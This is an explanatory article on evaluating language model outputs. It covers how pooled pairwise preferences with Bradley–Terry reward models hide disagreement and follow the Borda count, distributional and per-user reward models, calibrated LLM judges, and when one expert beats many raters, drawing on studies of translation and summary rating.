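Lyu and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2 and on a dataset of preferences between two pieces of code, with new human ratings for about 10% of the items. The table shows how much each set of predictions increased the effective sample size, compared with using the human ratings alone. With a 39% increase, 100 rated items are as informative as 139 would be without the predictions.

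| Predictions | Helpfulness | Code preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | +2% | −40% |
| NAPHA | +16% | +9% |
| Dirichlet calibration | +21% | +26% |
| Human-Residual Steering | +38% | +39% |

The original judge made the estimates for code much less precise. In this version of the method, the number of rated items varies by chance, and poor predictions can add more variation than they remove.

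These gains exclude some of the ratings that the method used. The researchers needed ratings to train the metric, and they needed full ratings for 40% of each test set to choose λ. The method therefore saves ratings only for a team that already has such ratings or will reuse the metric in many evaluations.

Random samples of new ratings can also correct for an unrepresentative training pool. If the new raters are a random sample of the product's users, the estimated average will be unbiased for those users, even if the metric was trained on ratings from quite different people. The correction applies only to the average, so the metric's forecasts for individual items will still reflect its original raters.

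## What is lost when people's pairwise preferences are pooled?

Pooling people's pairwise preferences hides how strongly each person feels, and whether a split vote means that raters were unsure or that they disagreed with each other. It can also rank an output first even though most raters prefer another one.

Many datasets contain choices instead of ratings, because raters often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give each a number. Developers use these choices to train reward models, which are learned metrics whose scores guide the training of a chatbot. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a score s and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

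P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A lead of 0.41 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 60%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise log loss on the raters' choices. The model uses the same scores for all raters, so it treats every vote for the lower-scoring output as noise.

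### Two meanings of a 60–40 split

If 60% of raters choose A over B, every rater might find the answers close and choose A six times in ten, or 60% might always choose A and 40% always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model gives A the same lead of 0.41 in both cases.

The distinction goes back at least to *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, in which Thurstone developed a similar model for a single observer who judges the same pair many times. To apply it to a group whose members judge each pair once, he also had to assume that the group is not "split in some curious way" over particular features of what it judges.

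Asking the same rater twice separates the two cases.

| | Every rater wavers | Two firm camps |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A on one occasion | 60% | 60% |
| Chooses A on both occasions | 36% | 60% |
| Makes the same choice both times | 52% | 100% |

Real raters seem to fall in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% if they had first called it much better and 59% if only slightly better. A rater who picks their favourite 80% of the time would repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If all raters were like this, a 60–40 vote would come from a pool in which about 67% leaned towards A. Ten people are too few for a precise figure, and some of the changed judgements may have been ties.

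A dataset can be useful in this way without repeating questions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that most practical methods can't use anonymous choices to estimate how much preferences vary between people, but that linking two choices by the same person is enough. The paper's method trains a model to predict both choices together. In the table, the chance that a rater chooses A twice is 0.6² = 0.36 for the waverers and 0.24 higher for the two camps. This excess measures how much raters differ.

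### Majority choice and average benefit

Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 3 from B and nothing from A.

| | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

Pooling pairwise preferences loses information about how much each person benefits. If 60% of people benefit more from answer A and 40% benefit more from answer B, and everyone chooses the answer that benefits them more, A wins even if B's average benefit is twice as high. The votes would be the same whether the minority gained 0.1 or 100 from B, because each person's vote shows only which answer they chose.

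Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. A chatbot trained on users' choices will mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to identify which option has the higher average benefit.

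Noisy choices can preserve some information about how much people gain. If each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the gains in the table as scores, those who gain 1 from A choose it 73% of the time, and those who gain 3 from B choose it 95% of the time. A's share of the vote then falls to 46%, and B wins. But Shirali and colleagues proved that, in general, anonymous choices still don't determine how options rank by average benefit.

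Raters can report that one answer is "much better", which gives a rough idea of how strong their preference is. But one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and a metric that gives more weight to strong feelings can favour the people with the most extreme views. Average benefit is therefore a reasonable target only if the designer has a defensible way to compare gains between people.

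### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

With more than two outputs, pooled scores can rank one output above another that most raters prefer to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model, fitted to enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an output by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

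Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer answer A to B, and most prefer it to C, but B has the highest Borda count. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that 42% of raters will prefer A to B, when 60% do. More data won't correct this, because one score per answer can't reproduce all three vote shares.

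B leads, but A would come first without C, an answer that everyone considers worse than B. The order also depends on how often C appears in the comparisons. If A and B are drawn equally often, A leads when C makes up less than 20% of the answers drawn, and B leads when C makes up more. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 survey questions, using scores they estimated for political groups. Changing how often each option came up could alter the Borda order for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

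Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's Borda count drops to 40% and A wins with 60%.

Pooling does less harm when people's opinions vary in the same way about every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled order matches the order by average benefit if the deviations from each output's average are independent and have the same distribution. This condition fails when some outputs are more divisive than others, which is common with jokes, refusals and political topics.

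### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each output. In one version, the metric outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Another version assigns a probability to each of several possible scores. If an answer wins some comparisons and loses others in ways that its text doesn't explain, training can account for this by increasing its spread.

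One test of the method used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful chatbot answer and others the less harmful one. The model was not told which question each rater had answered. The method detected the conflict, as the text explained only 0.53 of the variation in scores for the mixture, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone.

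The spread of scores can also make a metric more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. For the version with several possible scores, the rate was 32% using the mean of its distribution and 13% using a very low point, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

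This remedy doesn't overcome the limits of anonymous comparisons. The formula treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, although the same person judges both, and it only works if we assume a shape for the distribution. A wide spread is a good reason to examine an answer more closely, but it doesn't measure how much each group of raters would gain.

### Why people prefer different answers

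In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual raters' choices in two datasets of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes of disagreement, sometimes giving a pair more than one.

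| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One person asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and their agreement on the causes was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62).

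Metrics mostly fail to notice these divisions. The next table shows how often an LLM judge declared a winner instead of a tie.

| Human raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73% | 65% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 43% | 52% |
| Had strong preferences in both directions | 76% | 65% |

Reward models gave two answers similar score gaps whether raters agreed on a winner or were strongly divided. For one model that predicted helpfulness from 1 to 5, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when they were strongly divided.

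Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem, because the model still had only one score per answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than one on which raters agreed. Random guessing would score 50%, and Bradley–Terry models scored 44% to 49%. A model that predicted means and variances, trained on whether raters had strong preferences, slight preferences or none, reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It picked the preferred answer as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2 ratings reached 65%. Both models improved on Bradley–Terry, but their results are still too weak to rely on for a single pair.

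Picking a winner when people disagree can favour one policy over another. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the LLM judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them the dispute was over whether to comply, and the benchmark's judge chose compliance every time. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. Reporting them separately seems better, since developers also need to know how a chatbot handles contested requests.

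### A reward model for each user

A metric can avoid pooling by scoring answers separately for each user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares several ways of representing a user. Some methods learn scoring functions shared by all users, then fit weights on them for each user. If one function rewards detail and another brevity, a user's weights show how much they care about each. Another method, SynthesizeMe, turns the user's past choices into a written description and gives it to an LLM judge.

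Most users will label only a few pairs. *PerSPL* (2026) therefore adds a shared pool of unlabelled answers and uses the model's own predictions as extra training labels. The same answer can get different labels for different users. If the model's early estimate of a user's preferences is wrong, the error can spread to many of these labels.

The evidence for such methods comes largely from artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests on three widely used benchmarks. Two of them construct users' preferences from dimensions of quality, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. Real people are less consistent, as the repeated choices above show.

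In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. The paper's model weighs 12 features, such as whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. It predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge given the same personal information. This result covers only 291 pairs with clear preferences. The model uses the same weights for everyone, so it adapts to facts about the user but not to individual tastes.

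If a dataset doesn't identify its raters, a designer can still train several reward models whose votes split in the same proportions as the raters' votes. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train these models one at a time, each to correct the errors of those before it. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, five equally weighted models could match them exactly, with three voting for A and two for B. On four datasets, two to four models matched the raters' vote shares better than any single model that must give its whole vote to one answer in each pair. That is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley–Terry model could also output 60%.

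The separate models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. If 60% of raters prefer the longer answer to one question and 60% prefer the longer answer to another, the share who prefer the longer answer both times could be anything from 20% to 60%. Anonymous vote shares are consistent with every value in that range, and with infinitely many mixtures of raters.

### Judges that predict the vote

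A designer who needs only the vote share can train an LLM judge to predict it. Li and colleagues used supervised training for pairs with ten labels each and reinforcement learning for pairs with one. The reinforcement learning reward, 1 − (p − y)², falls as the judge's probability p moves away from the label y, whereas supervised training on text doesn't treat 0.69 as nearly the same as 0.70.

The table compares both methods with prompting the judge for a probability and with temperature scaling. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy. The last column shows how often the judge gave the same verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped.

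| Judge and method | Squared error in vote share | Calibration error | Same verdict after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt only | 0.126 | 0.118 | 73% |
| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised | 0.097 | 0.097 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.088 | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, prompt only | 0.182 | 0.185 | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.153 | 65% |
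| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 0.089 | 0.102 | 90% |

Both judges also predicted vote shares better with reinforcement learning than with temperature scaling, although Gemma's calibration error was slightly higher with reinforcement learning. Calibration error is a poor measure of vote-share prediction here, because Li and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority label. A judge that correctly predicts 60% on every 60–40 pair is always right about the majority, so it would be scored as underconfident by 40 percentage points.

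The reduction in position bias is large, but it may not come from predicting distributions. The training data included every pair in both orders, which by itself teaches a judge to ignore position. A judge trained on majority labels with the same swapped pairs would have been a useful comparison.

Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the smaller set of 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. It did worse than it had on 50,000 pairs with one label each, so the advantage of single labels doesn't come only from the training method.

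### If a ranking needs one order anyway

A leaderboard has to put one system first, and a company that trains a single chatbot needs a single reward. One could therefore object that predicting a distribution only postpones the pooling. For instance, Li and colleagues' judge gives an ordinary verdict if the designer picks whichever answer has a probability above 50%. Shirali and colleagues also want a single order, and they recommend learning a reward model for each type of user and then averaging the scores.

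Averaging vote shares can produce a different and better ranking than counting verdicts. Suppose system A wins six of ten comparisons by 55–45 and system B wins the other four by 90–10. Counting verdicts puts A ahead with 60%. Averaging the vote shares gives A only 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 10% = 37%, which is the share of all votes that A would receive. This helps only if the judges predict the vote shares accurately. In a test on 900 prompts, people preferred an older version of Gemma to a newer one 43% of the time. The judges' best prediction was 37% and their worst was 74%, which would have ranked the older version first.

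Keeping scores for separate groups also lets the designer change the weights. In the earlier example, B has the higher average benefit when 40% of people gain 3 from it. If that group makes up only 20% of a product's users, A's average is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, so A should come first. This calculation requires the size of each group's gain, which a predicted vote share doesn't include.

Some products don't need a single ranking for everyone. If the chatbot can tell which group a user belongs to, it can give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, for an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 1.2 for the best single answer. This works for matters of taste, such as length or tone, but a designer may want one standard for facts and safety.

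## When is one expert a better reference than many raters?

One expert is a better reference than many raters when the raters share a bias that averaging can't remove, or when a product must follow one consistent policy. The strongest evidence for expertise comes from machine translation studies in which professional translators and crowd workers ranked systems differently. But these studies used several professionals, so they support choosing skilled raters rather than relying on just one.

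### The benevolent dictator

Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up their evaluations, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator". According to *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), the expert can take advice from colleagues but has the final say on quality. The team then has no conflicting labels to reconcile and doesn't get stuck in arguments.

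In Husain's guide on hamel.dev, the LLM judge has to match a single expert's pass/fail verdicts and written critiques. The expert starts by reviewing about 30 varied outputs and continues until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. Each critique should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The team fixes any obvious errors in the product before building the judge, then puts some of the critiques into the judge's prompt as examples.

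Husain prefers a pass-or-fail verdict to a 1-to-5 scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. The critique preserves some of the detail that the verdict leaves out. In one of his examples, an assistant cancels a user's flight as requested and passes, but the critique includes a note that it should have asked for confirmation first.

Husain used this method at Honeycomb, a software company, to check whether an assistant had turned plain-language requests into good data queries. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, on more than 90% of queries. About half of the queries were failures, so the judge couldn't have reached that figure by passing every query.

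The figure may still be inflated, because Carter received the judge's verdicts and critiques along with the queries. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see a machine's answer first tend to accept it even when it is wrong. Carter also said that the judge's reasoning made him realise "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases". Some of the agreement may therefore have come from Carter adjusting his labels to match the judge's verdicts, which could have improved the labels or introduced the judge's mistakes into them.

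A fairer test uses labels the expert gave before seeing any of the judge's verdicts. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shreya Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled outputs for each kind of failure. The team can use 10–20% of them as examples in the prompt and 40–45% to guide revisions, and should save the rest for one final test. In that test, the team measures separately how many failures the judge catches and how many good outputs it passes. The result is still rough, because a judge that catches 36 of 40 failures could plausibly have a true catch rate from 77% to 96%.

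Husain makes exceptions for larger organisations and for products that span several domains or cultures. A multinational company may need several experts, and anyone who judges text in another language should also understand the users' culture. Husain and Shankar suggest that multiple experts label the same outputs independently, then discuss which part of the instructions caused each disagreement. The experts then rewrite the instructions and relabel the affected outputs, and one expert settles any remaining disagreements.

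The method can also fail if the product is too broad. Husain's example is a business chatbot that is supposed to do anything a user wants, because no single person is likely to be an expert in all of it. By contrast, a developer who knows the subject and can read enough outputs in a few hours may not need an LLM judge.

### One policy or many opinions?

Appointing one expert assumes that the team wants one standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks raters for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one policy. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its own rules needs prescriptive ones.

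To test the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, extends kappa to more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't make people more consistent. Röttger and colleagues suggest that raters with so little guidance fall back on their own views, and the two groups with low agreement did tend to disagree about the same posts.

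This experiment supports having one policy but weakens the case for one labeller. Twenty people with detailed guidelines applied the policy quite consistently, so an expert could write the rules and leave much of the labelling to others. Husain's critiques can serve as a first draft of those rules. They also show the expert's reasoning, so colleagues and users can challenge it.

High agreement doesn't show that the policy is good, though, because raters can consistently apply a bad rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the policy may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in the process. If raters received vague instructions, a dataset may be useless for either purpose, because nobody can tell whether a label reflects the rater's opinion or their reading of the policy.

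### When does the expert have the smaller error?

Suppose each item has a true score. A rater's error then has a steady part, the bias, and a random part that varies from item to item. For one expert, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance

For the average of n raters who share a bias and make independent random errors, it is

shared bias² + variance / n

More raters reduce only the second term. The table compares a consistent expert with less consistent raters on a 5-point scale.

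| Reference | Bias | Standard deviation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 |
| Three raters | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52 |
| Five raters | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.29 = 0.33 |
| A thousand raters | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.49 + 0.001 = 0.49 |

The expert does better than three raters, even though the raters have a smaller bias, but slightly worse than five. If the raters' shared bias is 0.7, no number of them can match the expert, because their error never falls below 0.49.

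By the same formula, three experts are much better than one. If all three have a bias of 0.3 in the same direction, the error of their average is 0.09 + 0.25/3, or about 0.17, which is about half the error of a single expert. If their biases are personal habits that cancel out on average, the expected error is a third of a single expert's, or about 0.11.

These calculations assume there is a true answer. That is reasonable when judging whether a summary contains a false date, but not whether a joke is funny. If the designer wants the average opinion of a product's users, a random sample of users has no bias by definition. If users' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of five would have an error of 0.29, lower than the expert's 0.34.

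A company can instead define the expert's settled standard as correct. The expert's bias is then zero, and the only error left is the 0.25 from inconsistency. Other raters' differences from the expert now count as bias, even if most users share them. Choosing the expert as the reference therefore isn't evidence that the expert is right.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

A bias shared by raters seems to be a real problem in machine translation. Freitag and colleagues, whose translators varied widely in severity, compared the translators' ratings with the official ones from the 2020 WMT competition. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, some by people and the rest by machines. The translators, professionals who marked errors, ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

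In the official ratings, however, one English–German human translation came last of ten. Linguists had produced it by rewording an existing translation as much as possible, so it was correct but far from literal. For Chinese–English, a human translation came last of the nine translations that WMT had rated.

These rankings may differ because the rating methods differed. For instance, WMT's Chinese–English raters were crowd workers who compared each output with a reference translation, while the professionals read the Chinese source. Freitag and colleagues therefore had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the same translations from 0 to 6 with the same instructions.

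| | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the reworded human translation, English–German | 5th | 3rd |
| Gap between best and worst average, English–German | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| Rank of the second human translation, Chinese–English | 7th | 2nd |
| Gap between best and worst average, Chinese–English | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The crowd workers ranked the other two English–German human translations first, so they could detect some differences in quality, but they saw much smaller differences between translations than the professionals did. The crowd's averages are noisier because the crowd gave only one rating per segment, while the professionals gave three. However, purely random errors wouldn't bring the averages closer together, and averaging over more than a thousand segments per system should cancel most of them.

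Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Adding crowd workers wouldn't remove such a preference, just as a thousand raters don't help in the last row of the earlier table.

When Freitag and colleagues compared rankings of the machine translation systems, almost all the automatic metrics matched the professionals' ranking more closely than the official crowd ratings did. For English–German, the metrics' average rank correlation was 0.64 with the professionals and 0.44 with the official ratings. For Chinese–English, it was 0.44 and 0.31. Testing the metrics only against the official ratings would have made them look worse than they were.

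When the ranking also included human translations, the metrics' average correlation with the professionals fell to 0.12 for English–German and 0.16 for Chinese–English. The metrics often ranked the better machine system higher, but they failed to rank the human translations, which were better still, above the machine ones.

### Skill, time or protocol?

More recent work suggests that much of the professionals' advantage may come from care and time. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview judged English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. They used a new protocol called RATE to judge eight translations of each of 497 segments.

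In RATE, the rater marks each error, chooses its category, rates its severity from 1 to 5 and explains it in a comment. The rater then scores the translation from 0 to 100 for accuracy of meaning and, separately, for fluency.

The researchers also recruited a control group of in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but didn't need a translation degree. They followed almost the same protocol as the WMT raters, marking errors as major or minor and giving one overall score, but their instructions included extra examples of errors. The table shows the median time each group spent on a translated segment and the average number of errors it marked.

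| Raters | Time | All errors | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT campaign | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Control group | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Professionals using RATE | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 | 2.59 |

The professionals took about eleven times as long as the WMT raters and marked seven times as many errors. But two-thirds of that increase also appeared in the control group, which used neither professional translators nor the new protocol. The control raters spent longer on each translation than the WMT raters and may also have been more skilled.

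The rest of the increase could come from the professionals' skill, their extra time or the RATE protocol, because all three changed at once. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that separating their effects would require the same people to use every protocol, which they couldn't afford. Nearly all of the additional errors were minor or negligible, and the control group almost matched the professionals on major errors.

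The professionals also earned twice the control group's hourly wage and took 2.6 times as long, so one of their ratings cost about as much as five from the control group. Popov and colleagues collected three control ratings for every translation to test averaging. The averages were more stable than single ratings, but they still separated the eight systems into six statistically distinct groups, while the professionals' scores separated them into seven.

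The control group placed the human translation third, even with three ratings per translation, while the professionals placed it first. Here, the protocol is a better explanation for the difference than less expert raters undervaluing human work. The control group's scale mainly measured how much of the meaning a translation preserved. On accuracy alone, the professionals also placed the human translation third, behind the same two machine systems. It came first only after the researchers averaged accuracy with fluency, where it had a clear lead.

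A longer list of errors isn't necessarily more accurate, since some marks may reflect personal taste. The study can check this only indirectly, by comparing what different raters marked. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had found. However, this calculation counts a segment as a complete match if WMT's raters marked nothing in it. They marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment, so at least 35% of segments must have had no marks.

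The professionals' overlap with the control group was lower, at 65% of the control group's errors. That is not much more than the 59% overlap between pairs of raters within that group, so careful raters still notice different errors. Each segment had only one professional rater, but the system rankings combine the work of all 13. The study therefore isn't evidence for trusting one translator's judgement.

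### Experts disagree too

Experts can disagree about the quality of a summary. For *SummEval* (2020), three people who had written papers on summarisation rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Their agreement in the first round, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.413, below the crowd workers' 0.492.

The crowd's higher alpha doesn't mean its ratings were better. Lyu and colleagues found that about half of the released records contain five identical crowd ratings. If the crowd workers had agreed only at chance level on the other half, alpha for the whole set would still be about 0.50. The copied ratings could therefore account for all of the crowd's apparent agreement.

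In a second round, the experts reviewed ratings that differed by more than two points, and their alpha rose to 0.713. They could see one another's scores, which the researchers acknowledged might pull the ratings towards the average. The increase probably came from both corrected mistakes and conformity. The experts still disagreed most about coherence and relevance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses the median of the three experts' ratings as its reference, which limits the influence of any one expert.

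Medical experts can disagree too. *CQA-Eval* (2025) found that, on long answers to clinical questions, GPT-4o agreed with experts about correctness and relevance roughly as well as the experts agreed with one another, and sometimes better. When a judge disagrees with a single expert in such a field, another expert might well agree with the judge.

A metric based on one person will also learn that person's habits. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English data, one translator deducted an average of 1.13 points per segment for problems with fluency, and another deducted 0.33. A metric trained only on the first translator's ratings would penalise clumsy English more than three times as heavily as one trained only on the second's. Correcting for their overall severity wouldn't remove this difference, because they differed much less on accuracy, where they deducted 3.31 and 2.51 points.

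The expert's standard may also change during the work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues observed nine developers grading an LLM's outputs and called such changes criteria drift. Two developers at first failed any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to match their earlier grades.

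Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle such standards, because people revise them in response to the outputs they see. Husain's method allows for this by having the expert review outputs before anyone writes detailed rules. But the expert then needs to review the early outputs again, or the judge will learn from a mixture of old and new standards.

Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the data a week later without seeing the original labels. With the 30 to 50 samples it recommends, that would be only three to five items, so relabelling all of them would be more informative. The expert's consistency also indicates how much agreement to expect from a judge. If an expert departs from their own standard on a random 5% of items each time, they will repeat about 90% of their labels, and a judge that applied the standard perfectly would agree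 with 95% of the expert's labels from either round. But relabelling can't reveal a steady bias, because the expert will probably repeat it.

### Having someone review the ratings

Having experts review existing annotations is a compromise between using one expert and using a panel. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested this with professional translators who mark and classify errors. Each translator reviewed annotations made earlier by themselves, a colleague or an automatic system, and could delete or change any marked error and add new ones. The table shows the changes as percentages of the number of errors originally marked.

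| Source of the first marks | Deleted, Chinese–English | Added, Chinese–English | Deleted, English–German | Added, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 11% | 30% | 10% | 41% |
| Colleague | 25% | 59% | 21% | 55% |
| Automatic system | 29% | 174% | 25% | 202% |

Translators reviewing lists of errors added more than they deleted, even when the lists were their own. This gives review an advantage over averaging. If two translators each notice 60% of real errors and work separately, the average of their penalties is still only 60% of what it should be. If the second instead adds to the first's list, and they miss errors independently, the combined list will contain 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the real errors. A second look can therefore reduce a bias that all raters share, if the bias comes from overlooking errors.

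Two people who have seen the same marks may agree just because they copied them, so Riley and colleagues compared separate groups. One translator reviewed their own annotations, while two others reviewed each other's. The researchers measured how often the groups agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. Agreement between single annotations was 52.6% for Chinese–English and 57.2% for English–German. After both groups had done their reviews, it rose to 56.6% and 65.9%. This is better evidence of improvement than the second round in SummEval, where the experts could see the ratings they were compared with.

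*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) also reports a rise in alpha after a second round, from 0.70 to 0.86. It attributes part of the rise to more comprehensive guidelines, so the extra review does not explain all of it.

Reviewers may still trust false marks. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to one document per language pair, on words that none of its three original annotators had marked. On average, reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. One English–German reviewer kept 79%, so a team that relies on a single reviewer could get one who accepts most false marks. Planting a few false marks is an easy way to identify such reviewers.

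Starting from an automatic system's marks also made the translators' ratings agree better with the reviewed human annotations in nearly all comparisons. It saved 12% of the time for Chinese–English but only 2% for English–German, so the main benefit was quality. The study compared reviewed annotations with single ones, not with the average of two independent ones. A second independent annotation would take about as much expert time as a human review, so the study doesn't show which is the better use of a second expert's time.

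Experts can also set the standard and let other people do most of the rating. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) first had candidates rate 20 samples that experts had already rated, and only 167 of 787 passed. It later excluded raters whose scores correlated too weakly with those of the others. This filtering removes careless raters, but it can also remove someone with an unusual but defensible opinion, so it suits applying a policy better than studying how opinions vary.

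A team with one main expert can also have a second expert check a small part of the work. If the two disagree, Chrome for Developers advises stopping to clarify the instructions before anyone labels more. The second expert should judge the items before seeing the first expert's verdicts, since otherwise they may simply approve those verdicts.

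## How is a metric tested when there is no single right answer?

When people disagree about an item, the fairest way to test a metric is to compare it with a human rater, scoring both against the same target on the same items. The usual test instead scores the metric against a pooled label, which smooths out the noise in individual ratings, but scores people against one another's noisy ratings. This can make an LLM judge seem better than a human when it isn't.

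### Smoothed targets and noisy people

Suppose each rating equals the item's average in the whole rater pool plus an independent deviation with a variance of 1. The average squared distance between two people's ratings of the same item is then 2, because the two variances add. The mean of five ratings has a variance of only 0.2, so a judge that behaves exactly like one more human rater has an average squared distance of 1.2 from that mean. Comparing this 1.2 with the distance of 2 between people makes the judge look better than a human rater, although it is no different from one.

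The held-out-rater baseline removes most of this unfairness. Researchers set one rater aside, pool the others' ratings and measure how close the held-out rater comes to the pooled label. They repeat this for every rater. In the example, a held-out rater's average squared distance from the mean of the other four is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, nearly the same as the judge's 1.2. The judge's figure is slightly lower because its target averages five ratings instead of four.

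Researchers can also treat the judge as an extra rater and compare it with each person separately. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) did this with 54 LLMs that compared answers with a reference answer. Four of the LLMs agreed with the three human raters at a level more than one standard deviation above the humans' average agreement with one another. The study calls these judges "super-consistent" and leaves open whether they are more reliable or are oversimplifying.

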